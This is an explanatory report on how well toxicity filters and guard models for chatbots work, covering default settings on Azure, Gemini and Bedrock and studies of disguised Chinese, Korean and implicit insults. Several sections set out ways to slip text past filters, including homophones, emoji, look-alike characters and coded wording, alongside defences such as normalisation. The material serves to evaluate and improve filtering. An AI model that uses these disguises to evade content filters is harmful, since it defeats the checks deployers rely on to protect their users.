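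In Meta's tests, Llama Guard's average precision across all levels of recall was also lower on ToxicChat (0.626) than on prompts labelled under Meta's own policy (0.945). Perspective API scored 0.532 on ToxicChat, where random guessing would have scored about 0.07. Part of Llama Guard's drop occurs because a message can be toxic under ToxicChat's rules without falling into any of Meta's six categories. A high score on the developer's own test is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work under a deployer's rules.

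ToxicChat later published results for OpenAI's free moderation service as it was in January 2024, and for a small model trained on part of the ToxicChat data. The table applies the approximate reported rates to 1,000 messages, 70 of them toxic.

| | OpenAI's moderation service, January 2024 | Model trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 85% |
| Precision | 55% | 80% |
| Toxic messages caught | 49 | about 60 |
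| Toxic messages missed | 21 | about 10 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 40 | about 15 |

The specially trained model made at most about half as many mistakes of each kind, but it had learned from messages labelled in the same way as the test. OpenAI's service needed a threshold of only 0.02 to catch 70% of the toxic messages. These results are out of date, but they show why a deployer should test a filter on its own customers' messages before choosing a threshold.

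Some disagreements about whether a filter has made an error come from different policies on what to allow. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that Alibaba released in September 2025, has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Deployers can treat controversial text as unsafe, which causes more false alarms, or as safe, which causes more misses. One version of Qwen3Guard, intended for streamed replies, judges each token as the chatbot writes it.

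### Why swearing often passes

Neither Llama Guard's original policy nor the text filters that Azure turns on by default have a category for profanity. Microsoft lists profanity as a separate risk in prompts for image generators, but its text filters concentrate on harm to people, so a harmless sentence such as "the bloody printer is broken again" is outside their focus.

Whether to allow swearing is also much more a matter of the deployer's taste than whether to allow hate speech. Few companies want a chatbot that demeans people for their religion, but a game studio and a bank will disagree about "damn". An optional word list can satisfy both, whereas blocking every swear word by default would annoy the studio. This is probably why profanity is the only category for which AWS offers a ready-made word list, according to its *GuardrailManagedWords*.

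Azure's earlier moderation service, described in Microsoft's *Learn text moderation concepts*, already treated profanity and offensive language separately. It matched profanity against a list of terms and used a trained model to score language that might be offensive. A deployer could therefore allow swear words while still checking for abuse, or block them without doing so.

DPD's chatbot swore but insulted only its own company, so the harassment and hate filters described here might well have let that reply through even if they had worked perfectly. A simple profanity list would probably have stopped it, but not the same criticism of DPD phrased politely.

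### A change of setting is not an evasion

A deployer overrides the defaults when it turns off an optional filter for a game, changes a threshold, or, as Azure allows, chooses a filter for a single request. Users can sometimes override them too. According to Microsoft, users of Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant, can turn off protection against harmful content in a conversation if their administrator has enabled the option. An employee might need to do this to summarise abusive emails from customers.

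A customer who disguises a request so that a bank's guardrail misses it is evading the filter, even though the bank could have turned the filter off. A deployer can also evade the filter in its own product. A company does this if Microsoft refuses to let it turn off Azure's filters and it has the model write in coded language to get around them.

A filter set to ignore low-severity insults is working as configured when it lets one through. Blocking these insults requires changing the setting, not training a better classifier.

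### Filters that were never on

A deployer may also believe that a filter is protecting its customers when it isn't running. Profanity and toxic text can then get through without any bypass, and the mistake can go unnoticed for months if the model rarely produces such text.

Gemini's default filter settings have changed. A programmer who learned to use Gemini in 2024 could reasonably assume that it blocks medium-risk text by default, but newer models do so only if the deployer turns that setting on. Google Cloud's guide is inconsistent about this: it gives "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but one of its code samples still labels medium blocking as the default.

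Whether a filter is on by default can also depend on the API. In Azure's older portal, some models from outside OpenAI come with a filter when software calls them through one particular API. Through another API, the filter is off unless the deployer adds it separately, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. The model may give the same kind of answers either way, so ordinary use wouldn't show whether the filter is on.

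Agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools, were another gap in filtering. In September 2025, Skytt asked in *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?* how to attach a filter to an agent, having found the option only for models. Another developer found that a custom filter worked in Azure's test window but not when an agent called the same model. A reply on Microsoft Q&A suggested that the older agent system might not be applying the filter.

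Microsoft now lets deployers attach a guardrail directly to an agent, where it overrides the model's guardrail. If an employee makes the model's guardrail stricter after a complaint, the change won't affect customers who use an agent with its own, looser guardrail.

On Bedrock, a guardrail normally applies only if the deployer's software names it each time it calls the model, so a company with 20 applications could forget to protect one of them. Since April 2026, AWS has let an organisation's administrators enforce one guardrail across all its accounts. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* explains that the guardrail then applies to every model call in the accounts the administrators select, even if the software doesn't name it.

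A deployer can find most of these gaps by sending a test message that the filter should block. Microsoft recommends this and describes the error that the filter should return. The test has to run in the finished product, since a filter that works in the provider's test window may not work in an agent. The message also has to exceed the chosen threshold in one of the filter's categories. A swear word would be a poor test of Azure's default filter, which might let it through even when working correctly.

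## Disguised spelling, other languages and insults without swear words

A filter that is switched on and set correctly can still miss text that any reader would find offensive, for three main reasons. The text may use different characters from the filter's training text, it may be in a language that was rare in that training text, or its meaning may be offensive though no single word is. Someone who respells a word to get it past a filter is evading it, but someone who writes an insult in Tamil, or phrases it very politely, usually isn't, because they may not know there is a filter.

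### What respelling does to a word

People often write "d*mn" to soften "damn", and readers recognise it at once. For a program, the two can have surprisingly little in common.

| What the program compares | "damn" | "d*mn" | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | damn | d*mn | Nothing |
| Tokens | damn | d, *, mn | Nothing |
| Characters | d, a, m, n | d, *, m, n | Three of four |

The split into tokens is an example, since each model has its own vocabulary. A model learns what a token means from the texts that contain it. The token "damn" occurs mostly in swearing, but "d" and "mn" occur in many kinds of text, so they are weak evidence of whether a sentence is profane.

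The spelling "d*mn" is so common on the web that a large model will have learned it. Unusual respellings are harder to detect. Anyone can invent one in seconds, but a developer has to collect examples and retrain the classifier to catch it. Early attacks on Perspective API exploited this with misspelled insults that scored lower for toxicity than the originals.

### Homophones and emoji in Chinese

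Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a writer can replace one with another and leave readers to sound the word out. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, attribute the habit's popularity to heavy censorship based on word lists. They took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, from a collection of Chinese social media posts and made two versions of each, replacing about 30% of the characters with homophones in one and emoji in the other. For the harmless half, they chose sentences containing swear words where possible, so that a model couldn't do well just by spotting swear words.

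They tested GPT-4o, three smaller language models that they had trained on another collection of offensive Chinese text, and an older classifier. The table gives the macro F1 scores when the instructions were in Chinese. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Original text | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector (older classifier) | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
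| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Every detector did worse on the disguised text, but most of the losses were modest. One likely reason is that 70% of each sentence stayed the same, often including other offensive words. The language of the instructions also mattered. When they were in English, emoji lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.764 to 0.621.

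GPT-4o could classify a sentence correctly without decoding its meaning. In one example, it rightly labeled a disguised sentence as offensive but couldn't explain the insult, which two Chinese-speaking annotators could reconstruct.

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on eight kinds of disguise. They started from 2,533 toxic sentences and discarded disguised versions that readers found too hard to follow. The rest scored 3.94 out of 5 for readability. The table shows the share of toxic sentences that each of four models flagged.

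| Model | Original text | Average of eight disguises | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 70% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 73% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 86% | 68% |

One of the eight disguises, replacing simplified characters with the traditional ones standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, did almost nothing to prevent detection. o3-mini still flagged 92% of the sentences, and GPT-4o flagged more than before, presumably because both models had learned from plenty of text in traditional characters.

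### Training on disguised Korean

Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, so a writer can change one letter in a block and still be understood. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied disguised reviews on travel sites and wrote rules for disguising text in the same ways. The rules change the sound, appearance, script or order of the text, or add decorative symbols.

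The KOTOX dataset starts from 2,294 pairs of sentences, each with a toxic and a neutral version. The researchers disguised every pair in three ways, producing 6,882 disguised pairs. They then trained three existing classifiers on either the plain or the disguised sentences and tested them on both. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Classifier | Trained on plain text: plain test | Trained on plain text: disguised test | Trained on disguised text: plain test | Trained on disguised text: disguised test |
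|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (English) | 76.7 | 65.9 | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa (English) | 91.9 | 70.0 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 89.6 |

Half of the sentences are toxic, so random guessing would score about 50. Before it was trained on the plain text, XLM-R scored 79.3 on plain text and 56.8 on disguised text. After this training, it was almost perfect on plain text but slightly worse than before on disguised text, where it did hardly better than guessing. It may have learned to rely on exact spellings.

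Training on disguised text raised XLM-R's score on such text by 36 points without harming its performance on plain text. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle disguises the rules don't cover. Even after training on the same kinds of disguise, HateBERT misclassified 36% of sentences with added symbols, which a human reader can ignore, compared with 27% of those with altered sounds.

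### Ten examples and a flood of false alarms

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve detection with far fewer examples. They either put ten examples of a disguise in GPT-4o-mini's instructions or trained the model further on ten. The model caught more toxic text with both methods, but the further training also made it flag over 30% of harmless sentences.

The table applies their rates for one disguise, splitting a character into its parts, to 10,000 messages. It assumes that 500 are toxic and that all 500 use this disguise.

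| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Toxic messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.0% | 2.7% | 295 | 257 |
| Ten examples in the instructions | 87.1% | 4.0% | 436 | 379 |
| Further training on ten examples | 98.1% | 30.6% | 491 | 2,906 |

Further training catches 55 more toxic messages than putting examples in the instructions, but it also causes about 2,500 more false alarms. Using 40 training examples instead of 10 didn't help, as the false-alarm rate was still 31%.

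The trained model often misinterpreted the text it flagged, and it seems to have learned to treat odd-looking text as toxic. Yang and colleagues found that it misinterpreted 74% of the split-character sentences they checked. It also flagged a harmless, emoji-filled joke by someone who admired a friend for running five kilometres a day.

KOTOX doesn't teach this shortcut because its neutral sentences are disguised too, so a classifier that flagged every disguised sentence would be wrong half the time. Yang and colleagues took their training examples from a collection of disguised *toxic* text. This may explain much of the difference, though they also used a different model and far fewer examples.

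People disguise plenty of text that isn't abusive, including the travel reviews behind KOTOX. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studies coded language in Chinese online reviews, where a diner who writes "newspaper eat" is only complaining about the food. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of coded reviews but with reduced precision, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of recall and precision. Even a perfect detector of coded language would not be enough for a toxicity filter, which must also work out what the code means.

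### Languages with less training text

Methods for detecting toxicity and training models against it are still less developed for languages with little digital text, for dialects and for speech that mixes languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). The survey adds that the data for preference training comes mostly from a few widely used languages. A model may therefore be less polite in other languages, and the filter that checks its output may be weaker too. SweEval (2025) found a similar gap, with models complying least often with requests for English swear words.

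For *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 425,000 passages in 17 languages for models to continue. They found so few toxic passages in nine of the languages that they had to translate about 70,000 from elsewhere. The web corpus they searched already excluded pages based on the same banned-word list that Google used for C4.

They tested 62 models, a few of them in all the languages. The table gives the average Perspective toxicity score of ten continuations per passage, with the languages grouped by how much text and other material is available in them.

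| Model | Most resources | Medium | Fewest resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity decreases as a language's resources increase. The averages mostly fit, but the differences are small, and BLOOMZ was least toxic in the middle group. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote at least one toxic continuation for 26%, 29% and 27% of passages in the three groups, which shows no clear trend. Part of the pattern could also come from differences in how Perspective scores each language, such as its high scores for German.

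The test probably understates the problem for rare languages because it doesn't include any. Jain and colleagues could use only the languages that Perspective supports. Even those with the fewest resources are fairly well represented online.

The gaps between languages were much larger in a 2025 competition in rewriting toxic text politely. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, reports a joint score out of 1 for each language. The entry came first in French with 0.802 and in German with 0.798. It also came first in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but with only 0.511. The leading score in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, was 0.491. The scoring was automatic, so part of the gap may come from weaker scoring tools for Hinglish and Amharic.

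A toxicity test translated from English can miss local insults. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore uses local slurs and expressions to test models in the languages of Singapore, including Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local variety of English. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, while the earlier detectors it names for rare languages cover about 200.

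A deployer without a good classifier for a language could translate messages into English and check the translation. In the passages that Jain and colleagues translated, toxicity scores before and after translation correlated at 0.725, so translation preserved much of the information a filter needs. But *Omnilingual MT* warns that translation can add toxicity that wasn't in the source or remove toxicity that was. The filter would then flag harmless messages or miss toxic ones. Translation also delays every message.

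### Insults that contain no offensive word

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a paper on detecting implicit hate speech, gives the example of a remark that a woman was promoted so quickly that she must know how to communicate with male bosses. The remark contains no rude word, even a disguised one, and the reader has to infer the insult.

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) tested five classifiers on implicitly toxic text from two sources. These were Latent Hatred, the collection of tweets from hate groups, and GPT-3.5 Turbo replies that human annotators had judged toxic. The table shows how much of this text each classifier missed.

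| Classifier | Missed in Latent Hatred | Missed in GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 73% | 97% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 75% | 97% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 42% | 75% |
| Classifier trained on hostile conversations with chatbots | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003, asked for a verdict | 11% | 58% |

All five did much worse on the chatbot's replies than on the tweets. The replies sounded reasonable but used sarcasm, euphemism and rhetorical questions, often together. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, since Perspective gave two published examples scores of only 3% and 5%.

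Wen and colleagues improved detection substantially by retraining a small classifier on 4,000 toxic replies by language models, together with the hostile conversations. It caught 82% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's toxic replies, while text-davinci-003 caught 42%. On replies by a second model that were even harder to detect, it caught 79%, compared with 37% for text-davinci-003. It also caught slightly more of the toxic text in ordinary hostile conversations than the classifier trained only on those conversations.

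However, these figures measure only recall, and Wen and colleagues don't report how many harmless replies the retrained classifier flagged. Without that number, a rise in recall can be misleading, as Yang and colleagues' results show. The training and test replies also came from the same two models. If the added examples were all toxic, as the description suggests, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise how those models write. A better test would include harmless replies from the same models and toxic replies from other models.

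The classifiers in this study are old, but the problem remains. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o often misinterpreted hateful metaphors. Switching to a different kind of filter can also replace one weakness with another. On English text, Jain and colleagues found that Llama Guard could identify subtle unsafe text, but Perspective was better at detecting open abuse.

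### Normalising characters before the check

The easiest way to counter disguised spelling is to undo it before the classifier runs. A normalising program replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, removes spaces inserted within words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into the letters they stand for. It needs no training and adds very little delay.

*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, tested disguised spelling on 520 prompts. Look-alike letters changed 5.5% of the classifier's verdicts, and digits in place of letters changed 7.1%. Normalisation, which reverses these disguises before the text is classified, cut the figures to zero and 2.4%. The paper acknowledges that the program was reversing disguises its own developers had applied, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

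Normalisation can also damage harmless text. Turning digits into letters would ruin a telephone number, so the Polish program leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. A longer list of replacements isn't necessarily better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, which look-alike characters can also fool. The full official list of these characters reversed 98% of the substitutions, and a shorter, hand-picked list reversed 62%. But the full list made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing as AI-written, while the short list didn't increase false positives for any of them.

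An asterisk is harder to reverse because it removes information. "D*mn" has only one likely reading, but "b*tter" could be "butter", "better", "bitter" or "batter".

Chinese homophones need a different kind of normalisation. Xiao and colleagues converted the text to pinyin, which writes Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, so that characters with the same pronunciation look the same. With the instructions kept in English, the conversion lowered Llama 3's score on the original sentences from 0.677 to 0.637 and left its score on the disguised ones at 0.637. This is probably because pinyin also merges different words that sound the same.

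They also gave the models both the characters and the pinyin, and concluded that this lowered every model's performance on disguised text. But their figures for GPT-4o show a small gain with Chinese instructions, from 0.727 to 0.741. Its score on the original sentences fell from 0.796 to 0.763. Few deployers would want that trade-off, because most messages aren't disguised.

### Reading characters instead of tokens

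A classifier can also work without a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The Perspective model described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* reads text as bytes, the numbers that computers use to store characters. At each position, it uses groups of one to four bytes and learns how much weight to give each group size. The inputs for "damn" and "d*mn" therefore differ by only one byte.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* tested this on English comments in which a program had disguised up to half of the letters. The byte-based model did better than the three comparison models at every level of disguise, though all of them got worse as more letters were disguised. After training on comments with 30% of their letters disguised, the byte-based model reached an AUC of 0.86, about the same as its score on plain text. A token-based model with the same extra training remained 0.021 below its original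 score.

Reading text as bytes slows the model down, because a text contains many more bytes than tokens. The developers shortened the input inside the model to reduce the delay, but the version they released in December 2021 still typically took about 200 milliseconds, at least twice Microsoft's estimate for a check on Azure. A smaller version took 45 milliseconds in a test with heavy traffic. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for disguised text at any particular threshold, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that the rate is low.

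Reading text as bytes does little to help a model detect insults that contain no offensive words. On a test of subtly toxic comments, the larger version of the model had an AUC of 0.607, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Restoring the original sentence

A more ambitious program reconstructs the intended text and passes it to the classifier. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) tested a filter that restored ordinary spelling before Perspective scored a comment. At a corruption rate of 50%, all but three of the filtered comments scored within 0.03 of the originals.

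Restoration is much harder in Korean. Lee and colleagues asked people and language models to restore disguised neutral sentences, and scored them by how many short sequences of characters matched the original. Three native speakers averaged 82 out of 100, which shows that the sentences were still readable. GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples, and Qwen2.5, a smaller model, scored 36 even after training on KOTOX. On 144 real reviews, the trained Qwen2.5 scored only 22.

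A program that restores disguised spelling can guess wrong and turn a harmless sentence into an insult, which the classifier will then flag, or turn an insult into something harmless. Using a language model for this is also slower than replacing characters from a table, because the model has to write out the whole sentence before the check can begin.

A chatbot that restores disguised text for a user can also reproduce the insult in it. Lee and colleagues asked models to turn disguised insults into plain, polite sentences. Giving the models five examples brought their sentences closer to the reference answers but also raised their toxicity scores, because the models often recovered the insult and left it in. Training on KOTOX reduced the toxicity, with Qwen2.5's average Perspective score falling from 11.5 to 4.4 out of 100.

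### Judging the sentence in context

Neither normalisation nor restoration helps with the remark about the promoted woman, since its spelling is already correct. To recognise the insult, a filter needs the surrounding conversation or some knowledge of the world, because the same words could be sincere praise if the woman teaches a course on talking to managers.

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has a language model write background information about a post, which a classifier then uses along with the post itself. Wen and colleagues wrote their own analysis of several undetected replies, and when they added it to the instructions, text-davinci-003 recognised the replies as toxic. This suggests that the replies had gone undetected partly because the model lacked background knowledge, but the researchers already knew that the replies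 were toxic when they wrote the analysis. A language model that writes the background doesn't have that information, and if it invents an insulting meaning, the classifier may flag a harmless post.

Context also takes time to process. A deployer could reduce the delay by running a fast classifier on every message and a slower language model only on those with uncertain scores, much as Google advises large publishers to use their moderators. That would work for many rude comments, but a polite insult that Perspective scores at 3% would never reach the slower model. To catch such insults, the deployer has to run the slower model on messages that look harmless.
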